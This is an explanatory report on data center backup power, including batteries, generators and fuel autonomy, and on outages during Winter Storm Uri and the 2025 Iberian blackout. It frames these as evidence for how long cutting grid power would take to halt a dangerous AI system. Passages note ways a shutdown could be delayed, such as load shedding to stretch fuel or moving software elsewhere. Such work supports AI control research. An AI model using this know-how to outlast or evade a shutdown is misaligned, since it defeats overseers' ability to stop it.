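# How data centers fared in major grid blackouts, and how long a power cut takes to stop computation

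## What keeps a data center running when the grid fails?

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Most data centers buy electricity from the public grid and keep batteries and diesel generators on site for when it fails. Large grid failures are rare, but several have happened in recent years. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the Texas grid operator kept some customers disconnected for nearly three days. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all grid power, which took 12 hours to restore in Portugal and 16 in Spain. These durations come from a list of documented grid failures in *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the power grid.

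What happened to data centers in such events matters for AI safety because one proposal for halting a dangerous AI system is to cut the electricity to the buildings where it runs. How well that would work depends on the time to stop, which is the time between when a data center loses grid power and when its servers stop computing. Based on the published ratings of backup equipment, it could be anything from several seconds to several days.

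Data centers normally have two stages of backup power. Batteries or a flywheel power the servers for the first seconds or minutes, then generators take over and run for as long as they have fuel. Some sites built for AI have few generators or none.

### The first minutes

The first stage is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries between the incoming supply and the servers. When the grid voltage drops, the UPS takes over the load within milliseconds, so the servers keep running without interruption. An operator can install one large UPS for the whole building or smaller units in the racks or even in individual servers (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

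Data center batteries usually last 5 to 10 minutes, with 15 as the worst case, according to Shreedhar and colleagues. Google Cloud (2026) gives about five minutes for a London facility that hosts part of its cloud. Microsoft's batteries power its servers for about 30 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft turns to hydrogen fuel cells for datacenter power*. A diesel rotary UPS uses no batteries. It joins a diesel engine to a spinning mass, whose stored energy powers the load while the engine starts. This stored energy usually lasts 10 to 30 seconds, according to Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers against its own widely used standard. That standard sets no minimum time, so designers decide how long the batteries or spinning mass must last.

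While the UPS holds the load, the backup generators, usually on-site diesel engines, have to start. In the London facility, a controller detects the fall in voltage, starts the diesels, and synchronizes them, which means bringing their alternating current into step so they can share the load. It then moves the site's load from the grid to the generators. Heavy switchgear carries out this last step, called the transfer. A typical requirement for the engine start alone is 10 to 30 seconds, according to Mission Critical Magazine, which rates diesel engines ahead of gas engines and turbines for starting quickly.

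All of this has to happen before the UPS battery runs out. A site with 30 seconds of battery has time for one attempt to start the engines. Five minutes is enough for a second attempt, and perhaps for a technician who has practiced to start them by hand.

Any generator may fail to start, so operators install more than they need. N is the number of units that the load requires. If a site needs five generators, an N+1 site has six, and one can fail without an outage. A 2N site has two complete sets of equipment. Operators apply the same approach to server racks. Data Centre World Madrid's *How a data center works from the inside* (2026) describes an Equinix site near Barcelona where each rack has two separate power lines and can keep running if one fails. Equinix is a colocation company, which means it houses many customers' equipment in one building.

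Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the chillers and pumps that remove it often have no UPS. They stop when the grid fails and restart once the generators are running, which can take several minutes. Uptime Institute's strictest level therefore requires cooling to remain stable until the cooling equipment has fully restarted. At lower levels, the rooms may warm up in the meantime, and they warm faster when the servers are packed more densely.

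Once the generators are carrying the load and cooling has resumed, the site depends on its fuel. Many large sites keep most of it in bulk tanks, often underground, and pump it to smaller day tanks beside the engines, which hold a few hours' worth. Designers usually size the pumps at two to four times peak demand so that they run only intermittently, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The nine major steps of designing generator fuel systems*. Other sites have no central store. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) describes one tank per generator. This removes a shared point of failure, but if a generator breaks down, the others can't use the fuel in its tank unless someone moves it.

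A site can also stop with plenty of diesel left. Uptime Institute's *Fuel System Design and Reliability* (2014), by its engineering vice president Keith Klesner, describes designs in which a single electrical panel feeds every fuel pump. Klesner also describes a slower failure caused by hot fuel. Most engines draw more diesel than they burn and return the hot surplus to the day tank. Over a long run, or in hot weather, this can heat the tank until the engine loses power or shuts down. The remedies are a fuel cooler or a return pipe to the underground tank.

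### How long the fuel lasts

The hours that a site can run on its stored fuel, with no delivery, are its autonomy. The calculation is a division:

autonomy (hours) = stored fuel (gallons) ÷ [burn rate (gallons per megawatt-hour) × actual load (megawatts)]

According to an industry figure cited by the tank maker Western Global, a 2-megawatt diesel generator burns 141.9 gallons an hour at full load, or about 71 gallons per megawatt-hour.

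Suppose a data center has a design load, the most power it is equipped to supply, of 10 megawatts and has 34,000 gallons of diesel in its tanks. At full load its generators burn about 710 gallons an hour, so the fuel lasts 48 hours. At half load they burn about 355 gallons an hour, and the fuel lasts 96 hours. That second figure is slightly too high, because diesel engines use somewhat more fuel per megawatt-hour when they run well below capacity. If they used 10 percent more, the fuel would last about 87 hours.

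Half load is plausible because operators rarely fill a building to its design load, and servers rarely draw their rated maximum. Machines that train AI models come closer than most. They average 70 to 80 percent of their rated power over a training run, according to Newkirk and colleagues. If a whole site ran at 75 percent of its design load, a 12-hour reserve would last about 16 hours and a 48-hour reserve about 64.

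An operator can also reduce the load by switching off less important servers. This is called load shedding, a term that grid operators also use for disconnecting customers. In the example, cutting the load to 1 megawatt would in theory stretch the 34,000 gallons to about 20 days, if all the fuel could reach the one engine still running. Published autonomy figures don't account for this. Stopping a particular workload by cutting the grid supply could therefore take much longer than those figures suggest, since the operator might switch that workload off last.

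Engineers size a tank by multiplying the engine's published fuel consumption by the chosen run time. GEFA, a Georgia state agency, has found that a supply of up to 72 hours is reasonable for most facilities, according to its *Fuel Storage Tank Program*.

An owner with two 24-hour fuel tanks will often claim 48 hours of stored fuel, but Uptime Institute credits only 24, because one tank may be out of service when the grid fails. The 24-hour figure is right for a customer who wants a guarantee, but the 48-hour figure is better for estimating how long a site might keep running after a deliberate power cut.

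Operators publish few figures for their own sites. The Microsoft fact sheet states that the company stores enough fuel to run its generators for "up to 48 hours", so a given site may hold less. Microsoft also says its generators run for less than three hours a year, to check that they work, so it almost never has to draw down the tanks.

On 26 October 2025, a disturbance in the utility supply moved all customers in an Equinix data center in Barcelona onto generators. Equinix said the site had more than 30 hours of fuel and still had N+1 redundancy, according to *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025) by ITLDC, a hosting company with servers there. The site returned to grid power that evening.

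| Stage of backup | Stated autonomy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Battery UPS | 5 to 10 minutes, 15 in the worst case | Shreedhar and colleagues |
| Diesel rotary UPS | 10 to 30 seconds | Uptime Institute |
| Stored fuel, minimum at every Tier | 12 hours at design load | Uptime Institute |
| Stored fuel, Microsoft | Up to 48 hours | Microsoft |
| Stored fuel, Equinix site in Barcelona, October 2025 | Over 30 hours | ITLDC |

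### Why a higher Tier does not mean more fuel

The 12 hours in the table are the minimum fuel reserve under Uptime Institute's Tier system, which grades data centers from I to IV. The minimum is the same for all four tiers. Tier I is basic capacity, and Tier II adds spare components, such as an extra generator. At a Tier III site, staff can take any component or power path out of service for planned work without shutting down the servers. A Tier IV site can also keep the servers running through an unplanned failure of any one of these.

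This is because each higher grade protects against one more kind of equipment fault, while a longer fuel reserve would protect against a long blackout. Uptime Institute regards the generator plant as a data center's only reliable source of power, and the grid as a cheaper alternative for everyday use. A certified site must therefore be able to carry its load on generators with no limit on running time. The owner has to judge how much diesel to keep beyond 12 hours, based on local risk and how quickly suppliers can deliver. Uptime Institute calls the 12 hours, which a committee of data center owners chose, a "starting point".

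The European standard for data center power supply, EN 50600-2-2, also grades sites by redundancy. Its certification criteria require fuel storage and a delivery contract but don't specify a number of hours, according to Shreedhar and colleagues. Their calculations use 12 hours as the shortest backup and Microsoft's 48 hours as the longest. That range is sensible given how little operators disclose, but both ends are stated figures, not measurements. A Tier IV certificate is good evidence that a site will survive a broken generator, but very little evidence of whether it would last two days or four without the grid.

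### Three events that reports confuse

News stories and status pages often use "power outage" for three different events. In the first, the grid fails, or at least the part that feeds the site. In the second, the building gets no power from the grid or the generators, and only the UPS is left. In the third, the servers stop. In a blackout that goes according to plan, only the first happens, as in Barcelona.

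All three happened at Google's London facility on 20 October 2026. The site normally has two grid feeds, but staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs. At 06:53 an underground cable outside the site failed and took out feed A. The generators should have started but didn't, because the controllers' voltage sensors were on the grid side of the open breaker, where feed B was still live. The control logic therefore detected a healthy supply and sent no start signal. For the same reason, the system blocked staff when they tried to move the load remotely. The batteries ran down, and the servers lost power at 07:00. The batteries were nominally good for five minutes but lasted about seven, presumably because the load was below its maximum.

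Staff switched the site to a standby grid connection, and power reached the server halls again at 08:20. Most customers did not regain service until 13:08, largely because storage devices that had lost power abruptly took a long time to recover. The halls were without power for 80 minutes, but Google Cloud counts the outage as 6 hours and 8 minutes. The length of an outage can therefore be a poor guide to the length of the power cut. Much of the work continued because it moved automatically to other Google sites in the region.

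Google has since corrected the control logic, and facility staff now practice the manual procedure twice per shift, including starting the generators by hand before the batteries run out. Incidents like this one become public because something broke, so they don't show how often backup fails.

Servers can also stop in a building that still has power. In July 2026, grid voltage dipped for three milliseconds at a data center in the Netherlands that hosts Google services (Google Cloud, 2026). Breakers opened on both grid feeds. The rotary UPS on side B took its load without interruption, but the one on side A failed. Two of the three affected rows of servers switched to side B, and the third tripped an overload breaker and lost power.

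The larger problem was overheating, which no amount of diesel on site would have prevented. The chiller controller had dropped offline during the dip, and the pumps that circulate chilled water did not restart, so the chillers had electricity but no water flowing through them. Construction work had taken the spare cooling system out of use. Six storage clusters overheated and shut down 68 minutes after the dip. After about two hours the hall reached 44°C, past the safe limit for the machines, and within three and a half hours Google's engineers had shut down everything they could still reach.

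## How did Texas data centers fare in Winter Storm Uri?

As far as anyone has reported, the large commercial data centers in Texas kept their servers running through Winter Storm Uri. At least three other sites lost power to some or all of their servers in the first two days. In the only case explained in detail, the switching equipment failed. No operator has said it ran out of fuel, although some ran lower than they wanted.

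### How the grid failed

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances a grid that covers most of the state and can import only about 1,000 megawatts from its neighbors. During the night of 14 February 2021, as temperatures fell toward 8°F (−13°C) in Dallas, power plants froze or ran short of gas. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered the first deliberate power cuts. The grid's frequency soon fell so far that operators had nine minutes to raise it before another 17,000 megawatts of plants tripped offline, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators raised the frequency in a little over four minutes.

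Load shedding peaked at 20,000 megawatts by 7 p.m. that day, more than a quarter of the highest winter demand on record, and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

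The grid as a whole never went down, and whether a data center kept grid power depended on its circuit. In Austin, the city disconnected every circuit that didn't serve critical users such as hospitals and fire stations, according to Austin Monitor's *Winter weather shuts down the city* (2021). FiberTown, a colocation company, said its site in Bryan never had to leave the grid because emergency call handlers worked in the same building. Uptime Institute's *Extreme Cold Weather* summarizes an impromptu roundtable where operators said that ERCOT had planned to rotate the cuts among customers, but that at first most circuits that lost power stayed dark.

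### Time on generators

Texas had nearly 200 commercial data centers at the time, and companies ran many more for their own use, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Data Centers Rely on Generators Amid Power Emergency*. About a dozen operators have described what happened at their data centers, but only a few gave durations in hours.

Digital Realty, a colocation company, had 15 sites in Texas, 13 of them in the Dallas area. Four in Dallas and the one in Houston ran on generators for an extended period, according to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge. Benny Furtick, a technical operations manager at the company, told the trade magazine DCD (2021) that the grid failed for 10 to 14 hours at a time in Houston and 6 to 12 in Dallas. Other sites in Dallas and Austin never lost grid power. People on the ERCOT grid who lost power went without it for 42 hours on average, according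 to a University of Houston study that DCD cites. Furtick didn't say how many cuts each site had, so the sites' total time without grid power may have been closer to that average than the individual cuts suggest. A tank holding 24 hours of fuel would have outlasted any single cut that Digital Realty described.

The longest run on record is at TRG Datacenters in Houston, which switched to generators on Sunday 14 February and went back to the grid on Friday 19 February. It ran on generators by choice, since grid power was available at the site for most of the week, according to the company's press release (TRG Datacenters (2021)). The day before the switch, staff ran extended tests on the generators, topped off the tanks and parked a reserve fuel tanker on site. This is decent evidence that well-prepared engines can run for about five days in severe cold. It doesn't show how long the site could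 run on its stored fuel, because TRG didn't publish its load, the diesel it burned or any deliveries.

An employee of another operator told Data Center Knowledge anonymously that the company's entire Texas capacity ran on generators for two days. Evoque, a colocation company with two sites near Dallas, also switched voluntarily, running its Allen site on generators for 15 hours to return several megawatts to the grid.

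Other companies gave only general assurances that they had kept their sites up, switching to generators when needed. DCD listed DataBank, Skybox, TierPoint, QTS and Aligned among them. CyrusOne reported 100 percent uptime at 12 data centers, with minor cooling problems. Microsoft, which has a large cloud hub in San Antonio, said only that it was monitoring the situation, and the big cloud providers listed no problems on their status pages.

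The time a data center spent on generators is a poor measure of how long it lost grid power, because some operators stayed on generators to relieve the grid or to avoid switching back and forth as the power came and went. Kuhnke (2021), in *Infomart Dallas is on generator*, told a mailing list of network operators that a major Dallas site had left the grid. One person who replied guessed that the site was being paid to do so, and another said that Texas data centers often do this for money on hot summer days. Neither claimed direct knowledge. During a winter storm in early 2026, the US energy secretary let grid operators, including ERCOT, call on data centers' backup generators, according to Luke and Harrison (2026), in *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*.

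By contrast, several operators at the Uptime Institute roundtable said they had switched from generators back to the grid as soon as the utility began rotating the cuts, because they worried about getting more fuel. This makes Uri an easier test than it first appears, since an operator facing a deliberate power cut couldn't go back to the grid for a few hours to save diesel.

Nearly all of this comes from the operators' own press releases, emailed statements and interviews with the trade press. Their claim that they stayed online is the easiest part to believe, because a colocation company's customers would notice an outage and complain publicly, as customers of some other sites did that week. Bob Gill, an analyst at the research company Gartner, said that the major providers he covers reported no outages to him and that few clients were calling, according to TechTarget's *Texas power outage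 flags need to revisit business continuity*.

Statements about fuel deserve less trust because customers can't check the tanks. During the storm, a Digital Realty executive told Data Center Frontier that the company had gotten fuel without trouble. Furtick sounded much more anxious in DCD's April issue.

### Getting diesel through the ice

Every operator DCD interviewed said it had at least 48 hours of diesel on site, enough for any one of the cuts Digital Realty described. But on the Monday morning nobody knew how long the cuts would last, so data centers, hospitals and utility crews all wanted deliveries at the same time.

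Texas had plenty of diesel, but suppliers struggled to deliver it. Fuel depots had lost power and couldn't pump it into trucks, and truck stops had either run dry or lost power. Scott Fisher of the Texas Food & Fuel Association told Data Center Knowledge that operators who called their usual supplier were told either to wait or that no truck could reach them. In many parts of the state, he said, the roads were so icy that no trucks moved for days. Some operators at the Uptime Institute roundtable also said fuel trucks couldn't reach their sites. The anonymous operator that spent two days on generators found no supplier willing to guarantee a delivery time and eventually bought fuel from another state.

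Digital Realty had a better contract than most. Its supplier, Foster Fuels, promises to get a truck to any Digital Realty site within 24 hours of a request and to send more after that. Foster, which is based in Virginia, brought the fuel in from outside Texas, but the interstates from Louisiana to Houston were shut and the trucks arrived shortly before the 24 hours ran out. Furtick said the sites never got to the point of running out of fuel. Digital Realty then found that it had more than enough diesel in Houston and redirected deliveries to Dallas. Another layer of ice formed that night on the highway between the two cities, and the trucks had to drive at about 5 miles an hour, but they reached Dallas.

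Fuel deliveries came close to missing their deadline, but it isn't clear how much fuel was left in the tanks. If the sites had 48 hours of fuel when the grid failed and staff ordered more immediately, the tanks would have been about half full when a truck arrived 24 hours later. Todd Lawrence, who manages network infrastructure in the Americas for the internet company Akamai, told DCD he could picture a slightly worse storm in which the trucks didn't get through.

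By 22 February, Foster had sent out more than 110 trucks, brought fuel from 12 states as far away as Utah and Ohio, and delivered about 500,000 gallons. Its customers included 15 data centers and four hospitals, according to Foster Fuels' *Fuel Company Delivers Emergency Fuel After Power Outages in Texas* (2021). At the burn rate of 71 gallons per megawatt-hour used earlier, 500,000 gallons of diesel would run 15 data centers drawing 10 megawatts each for about two days. The data centers received less than that, since some of the fuel was gasoline and much of it went to other customers. A large tanker holds about 10,000 gallons, according to Fortune (2021), so a 10-megawatt site needs one about every 14 hours. A week after the freeze, about one in seven Texas gas stations still had no fuel.

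Netrality, another colocation company, had enough fuel on site that it needed no deliveries during the storm. Its building at 1301 Fannin in Houston holds 65,000 gallons, which the company says can last 7 to 10 days. At the same burn rate, that implies a modest load of about 4 to 5 megawatts. Josh Maes, its chief operating officer, said the company hadn't fully appreciated the value of the big tank until then.

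The cold also affected the diesel. Wax in the fuel begins to crystallize at around 20 to 25°F (−7 to −4°C) and clogs the filters, which engineers call gelling. Water in the fuel can freeze at up to 30°F (−1°C), which is harder to diagnose because the blocked filter looks clean. Suppliers in colder states add a winter treatment, but Texas diesel is typically untreated. Will Rohrig of Foster Fuels explained this in DCD's *The definitive account of February's Texas power outage* (2021), a sponsored article. Foster hadn't been recommending the treatment to customers in Houston because it didn't seem worth the money.

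Chris Brown, Uptime Institute's chief technology officer, said some generators malfunctioned because their fuel had gelled, and others wouldn't start. He said a common reason generators don't start is that the starter battery fails in extreme cold. Data Center Knowledge couldn't find out which operators had these problems.

### The Infomart in Dallas

People worried most about the Infomart, an Equinix-owned building in Dallas where many networks connect to each other. Lawrence said that most of the region's connectivity runs through it.

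The best evidence is a notice that Equinix sent its customers late on Monday 15 February. Sundberg (2021), a customer, reposted it in the mailing list thread that Kuhnke had started. The data center had switched to its generators at 02:46 that morning. At 21:58, one generator had 38 hours of fuel left and two others had 48. A delivery was due at 10:00 the next day, and Equinix intended to stay on generators until the grid was stable. If no fuel had arrived since the switch and the load was steady, the generators had started with roughly 57 to 67 hours of fuel. This is one of the few published fuel readings from the storm. The figures come from the operator, but Equinix gave them separately for each generator, to paying customers who were deciding whether to move their work elsewhere.

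Accounts of what happened next are secondhand. Lawrence told DCD that Akamai had heard Equinix was down to about 12 to 16 hours of fuel and wasn't providing good information. Anthony Froelich of FiberTown said that someone with equipment at an Equinix site in Dallas had told his company it was down to the last eight hours. Neither saw the fuel level firsthand, and Froelich's contact may have meant a different building, since Equinix had several there. The figures are possible. With no delivery, the generator with 38 hours left would have been down to 16 hours by about 8 p.m. on Tuesday and to 8 hours by about 4 a.m. on Wednesday. For that to happen, the truck due on Tuesday morning would have had to be at least ten hours late.

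Equinix told Data Center Knowledge that it had given all affected customers regular, transparent and conservative estimates of the fuel level for each generator. If the estimates were conservative, there was more fuel left than customers thought. The building did not lose power and eventually went back to the grid.

Akamai, whose content delivery network keeps copies of websites and other material on servers close to users, began moving applications and traffic elsewhere as a precaution. Most of its computing capacity in the region was in six other data centers around Dallas, but it worried more about its routers in the Infomart, which linked those sites to the rest of the internet. Its staff tracked fuel and staff access at every Texas site in a spreadsheet. Anyone trying to stop a computation by cutting the power could face the same response, since two days of fuel would also give the operators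 two days to move their software, if they had somewhere to put it.

### Which sites went dark

Several organizations lost services that week and blamed data centers in Texas. Most of the reports appeared during the storm, when the hosting companies were still mostly unknown, as DCD's *Texas data center outages knock out Greyhound, Availity, Cali Medical Association* (2021) acknowledged. The service that failed was Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance for people on low incomes, not the medical association named in the headline.

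| Service | When it was down | Stated cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medi-Cal website | About 2 a.m. on 15 February to 6:30 a.m. on 17 February | Weather-related power outage at an IBM data center in Dallas | TechTarget |
| Austin city website and 311 information line | Early morning to about 3 p.m. on 15 February | Outage at the city's data center, reason unknown | Austin Monitor |
| Availity, a health data network | 11 hours on 15 or 16 February (accounts differ) | Failed power transfer at a Dallas data center | TechTarget, DCD |
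| State Farm, an insurer | From 15 February, mostly restored by midday on 17 February | "Extreme weather" | TechTarget |
| Greyhound ticket sales | Not stated | Power outages in its data centers | DCD |
| Dane County Credit Union online banking | Not stated | Outage at a Texas data center | DCD |
| Dreadnought, a video game | Offline on 17 February | Weather in Texas | DCD |

Medi-Cal's website went down about 40 minutes after ERCOT's first order to shed load, and CalMatters (2021) also reported that it was out from Monday to Wednesday morning. A data center with working generators doesn't run out of fuel in 40 minutes, so either the generators never took over the load, they stopped soon after they did, or this equipment had no generator behind it. IBM cited freezing temperatures and rolling blackouts in its statement but didn't explain what broke. The site took more than two days to come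 back, while other data centers nearby ran normally that week.

Austin's small data center also failed, early in the morning on the worst day of the storm. The city's spokeswoman did not know whether ERCOT's cuts were the cause. City officials had to supply a generator, so the site presumably had none that worked. The website and phone line were back by mid-afternoon that day, and the city expected to run the generator until the grid returned, probably a day or two later.

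Availity's outage is the only one that has been properly explained. Its hosting company had switched successfully between grid and generator power during the rolling cuts in the preceding hours, but then a fault between two redundant control switches cut power to Availity's equipment. The hosting company restored power within an hour, but the abrupt loss had also knocked out the system that Availity's engineers use to reach their machines remotely. They decided that repairing the Dallas site would be quicker than moving to their backup site in Atlanta. Service was out for much longer than the power, as at Google's London facility.

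This outage also shows a drawback of rotating the cuts. Each rotation requires a transfer to the generators and another back, and either can fail, so repeated cuts create more chances of failure than a single long one. The operators that chose to stay on their engines all week probably had this in mind.

State Farm declined to say more. It has a large data center in Richardson, near Dallas, but nobody has confirmed that the site lost power. Dreadnought is the only service on the list whose reported outage dates from as late as 17 February, two days into the cuts, about when a site with 48 hours of fuel and no deliveries would have run out. Its owners gave no details, and the timing alone doesn't show that it ran out of fuel.

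There were probably other failures that never made the news. Simon Killen of E+I Engineering, which makes electrical switchgear, told DCD in a sponsored article that the main data centers had stayed up "by all accounts", but many smaller ones hadn't. He guessed that their generators had failed to synchronize or hadn't received a start signal, or that nobody was there to start them by hand. He named no sites, but the little information in other reports is consistent with smaller sites doing worse. Companies with servers in their own offices had even more trouble, and IT consultants spent the week helping them back up their data and shut down in an orderly way.

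### The supercomputer center with no generators

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin runs supercomputers for researchers and has no diesel generators. Its executive director, Dan Stanzione, told DCD that the center usually draws about 6 megawatts, with peaks of 9. The utility never cut the center's circuits during the storm because it counted as critical infrastructure.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) shut down most of its machines to leave more power for people whose homes had none. Staff began on Monday morning, let running jobs finish and switched off equipment as it became idle over the next 24 hours. The load fell below 1 megawatt and stayed there until Friday morning.

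That cut of more than 80 percent took about a day, and the slow pace was meant to avoid interrupting work. A commercial operator low on diesel could do the same to stretch its fuel, but none has reported doing so during Uri, perhaps because customers pay for uninterrupted power.

Stanzione was afraid to turn everything off because still water in the cooling system's pipes could have frozen and burst them. The system holds about a million gallons of chilled water, some of it in pipes throughout the building. Staff left one pump running slowly to keep the water moving. Pipes in a university building across the street did burst. If the utility had cut TACC's circuits that week, the supercomputers would have stopped at once, or within minutes if batteries were protecting them, and the pump would have needed another source of power.

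## How did data centers fare in the Iberian blackout of April 2025?

Most operators that have described the blackout of 28 April 2025 kept their servers running on generators until the grid returned. At least three sites in Madrid and Lisbon lost power, as did an unknown number of smaller ones. The recorded failures came roughly four to six hours after the grid went down. Where operators or their customers gave a cause, it was a generator breakdown rather than a lack of fuel.

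Nobody in Spain or Portugal had any warning of the blackout, whereas Texas operators had a weather forecast before Winter Storm Uri, and at least one of them topped off its tanks the day before. All of the mainland lost power at once, so operators had no grid to return to, and filling stations and mobile networks failed the same afternoon. A deliberate power cut could be just as sudden, but if it hit only one data center, the fuel pumps, roads and phones around it would still work.

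### How long the grid was down

The Spanish system collapsed at 12:33:24, according to CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. Shreedhar and colleagues report that an overvoltage in southern Spain had disconnected power plants, the losses cascaded, and the peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid. About 15,000 megawatts were lost in five seconds, according to Beck Peccoz (2025) in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk about the event as seen from ESpanix, an internet exchange in Madrid.

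The usual figures for the blackout's length are 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, which seem to measure how long it took to restore each country's whole grid. Most customers waited less because the operators restored supply area by area. Parts of ten Spanish regions, including areas of Catalonia and Andalusia, had power again by about 17:00, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish transmission grid. About an hour later it reported supply in parts of Madrid, Valencia and Murcia. By 06:00 the next morning, more than 99.5 percent of Spanish supply was back (SmartGridsInfo, 2025).

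Some places in Madrid waited as long as 12 hours for power to return, according to Stauffer's *3 Questions*, an interview with an MIT researcher. The only much longer figure, about 23 hours, comes from emergenCITY, a German research center, and is hard to reconcile with the Spanish restoration data.

For a data center, the important time is when its own supply returns, but only a few sites have published it. A data center near Valencia waited 10 hours and 3 minutes, and a network site in Lisbon waited about 9 hours. According to Beck Peccoz, power returned at around midnight, which would be a wait of eleven and a half hours. No site on record waited much longer than 12 hours, so the blackout didn't test whether backup fuel would last into a second day.

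### What the operators reported

At the time, Spain had an estimated 156 operating data centers and Portugal had 41. DCD surveyed operators that week, and BeBeez also published the survey as *How did Iberian operators fare in the great power cut?* (2025). Equinix said its data centers in both countries stayed fully operational. Iron Mountain, Nabiax, Data4, Global Switch and Nixval gave similar accounts of their Spanish sites, as did Start Campus of its site in Sines, Portugal. Edged said its live Spanish facilities had seen no significant impact. For NTT's Madrid site, DCD relied on staff posts, which described a clean switch from the grid to the UPS and then to generators.

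Nixval's chief executive said some customers who couldn't get through by phone had driven to the data center in Valencia to check that their services were up. The survey includes no statements from Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, which also have facilities in Spain.

Only one operator published a timeline. Occentus Network, a hosting company in Paterna, near Valencia, lost grid power at 12:33 and switched back to it at 22:36, according to its customer notice, *Comunicado evento eléctrico nacional 28/04/2025* (2025). The company reported no effect on its services. It said that it could run for days on its own fuel and refuel without stopping the engines, but it didn't have to do either.

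UpCloud (2025), a cloud company with a data center in Madrid, reported no visible interruption. It had less redundancy after the transfer to backup power, and some of its outside network connections dropped briefly because the providers' equipment rebooted after suddenly losing power. Its link to an internet exchange was down for a few minutes. So at least some of the network equipment UpCloud depended on had no working battery backup, though UpCloud's own servers did.

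NetActuate, which runs a global network with a site in Madrid, disclosed more than most, reporting "momentary generator issues" there. Those issues, along with problems at other carriers, briefly cut off customers who had no other connection.

As in Texas, almost all of this evidence comes from the operators themselves, and those that fared well had more reason to reply to DCD. Their statements are probably true, but they cover only a small share of the roughly 200 data centers on the peninsula, and none run by the kind of operator most likely to have had trouble.

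### Why internet traffic fell when the servers were still running

The most widely reported sign of trouble was a sharp drop in internet traffic. An internet exchange is a set of switches, housed in one or more data centers, through which networks hand traffic to each other. Within minutes of the grid failure, traffic at four of the largest exchanges on the peninsula fell by 33 to 70 percent, according to *When the Lights Went Out*, Hohlfeld's account of a study by a team from the University of Kassel and the exchange operator DE-CIX. Traffic at DE-CIX's Madrid exchange fell to about 252 gigabits per second, from a typical level of around 1,000, according to Converge Digest. DE-CIX said its own infrastructure stayed up throughout.

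Traffic fell mainly because users had lost power. A home router without electricity sends no requests, so servers in a data center can be running normally and have no requests to answer. Traffic at the four exchanges settled at about its usual overnight level, as one would expect if most people had gone offline but the equipment had not. The mix of remaining traffic also fits this explanation. According to emergenCITY, content delivery networks and international transit (traffic that only passes through the region) held up best, while gaming and business services almost disappeared.

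The number of distinct Spanish IP addresses sending traffic to NetActuate's network fell by up to 75 percent. Most of the lost traffic did not reappear on another route. If data centers had failed while users were still online, some of the requests should have moved to servers elsewhere.

Aben and de Kock (2025) analyzed routing data for RIPE, a forum of European network operators, and also concluded that the equipment connecting networks was far more resilient than traffic levels alone would suggest. The data come from BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), which internet networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Networks withdraw an announcement when a connection is lost. Cloudflare reported that the number of announced blocks of ordinary (IPv4) addresses in Portugal fell by only about 1.2 percent, while the Portuguese traffic it measured dropped by half at once and by about 90 percent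 within five hours.

The routing data also show a slower loss as the day went on. Cloudflare saw the Portuguese networks shrink further after 16:00 UTC (17:00 in Portugal and 18:00 in Spain), about five and a half hours into the blackout, and suggested that backup power was running out. benjojo (2025), posting data from a routing monitor, counted about 5,000 address ranges missing from the global routing table that afternoon and about 10,000 by late evening, and also blamed exhausted batteries and generators.

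Neither had direct knowledge of what was failing, and much of it was probably outside data centers. Mobile data service lasted about two hours and calls about four, according to Beck Peccoz. NetActuate reported that many fiber amplifier sites, which are usually remote and unstaffed, went offline when their backup power ran out. A data center can therefore be cut off from its users while all its servers are still running, so lost traffic or a lost connection would not show that a computation had stopped.

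### A major data center loses its generators

The most serious recorded failure happened hours after the grid went down, in a building that had successfully switched to generators. Hohlfeld's team found it while studying the wider blackout.

The study combined traffic measurements from the four exchanges, probes that tested which internet addresses in the region still answered, and BGP data from monitors around the world, which showed the routes that networks had withdrawn. It also used reports of amateur radio signals. A radio operator needs electricity to transmit but not an internet connection, so these reports helped to distinguish places that had no power from places that had power but no internet. Some radio operators came back on the air before the network data showed a broad recovery.

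The key measurement was the number of BGP sessions, which are standing connections between two routers, at one exchange. Each member of an exchange can keep a session with a shared machine, the route server, which passes that member's announcements on to the others. If a member's router loses power, its session ends, so the number of live sessions is a much better guide than traffic to how much equipment is still running.

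Hours into the blackout, that count dropped substantially and traffic fell for a second time, because the backup diesel generators at a large data center had begun to fail, cutting power to parts of the building. Hohlfeld doesn't explain why they failed. The failure at this one building disturbed global routing more than the blackout across two countries had.

When the grid failed, the large routers in data centers stayed on and kept announcing their routes, so most of the world's routing tables did not need to change. When this building lost power, its routers went off, and other networks had to find new paths to everything behind them. Many networks keep their equipment in the same few places. In a European sample of 552 facilities that house exchanges, Shreedhar and colleagues found that 255 host more than one.

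Hohlfeld names neither the building nor the hour, but there are some strong hints. Three companies with services in Madrid logged an outage there at almost the same time:

| Company | First report | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| M247, a hosting company | 16:25 | Major outage at 18:03; at 20:57, staff were still restoring minimal power | M247 |
| Tailscale, a private networking company | 16:25 | Provider in full disruption at 16:30, connectivity back at 17:05 | Tailscale |
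| Fly.io, a cloud company | 16:31 | Power back by 17:28 | IsDown |

The times come from two companies' own status logs, M247's *Spain* (2025) and Tailscale's *Madrid DERP Server Degredation* (2025), and from IsDown's *Outage in Fly.io* (2025), an outage tracker's copy of Fly.io's log. None gives a time zone. If the times are in UTC, as on many status pages, the trouble began at about 18:25 in Madrid, just under six hours after the grid failed.

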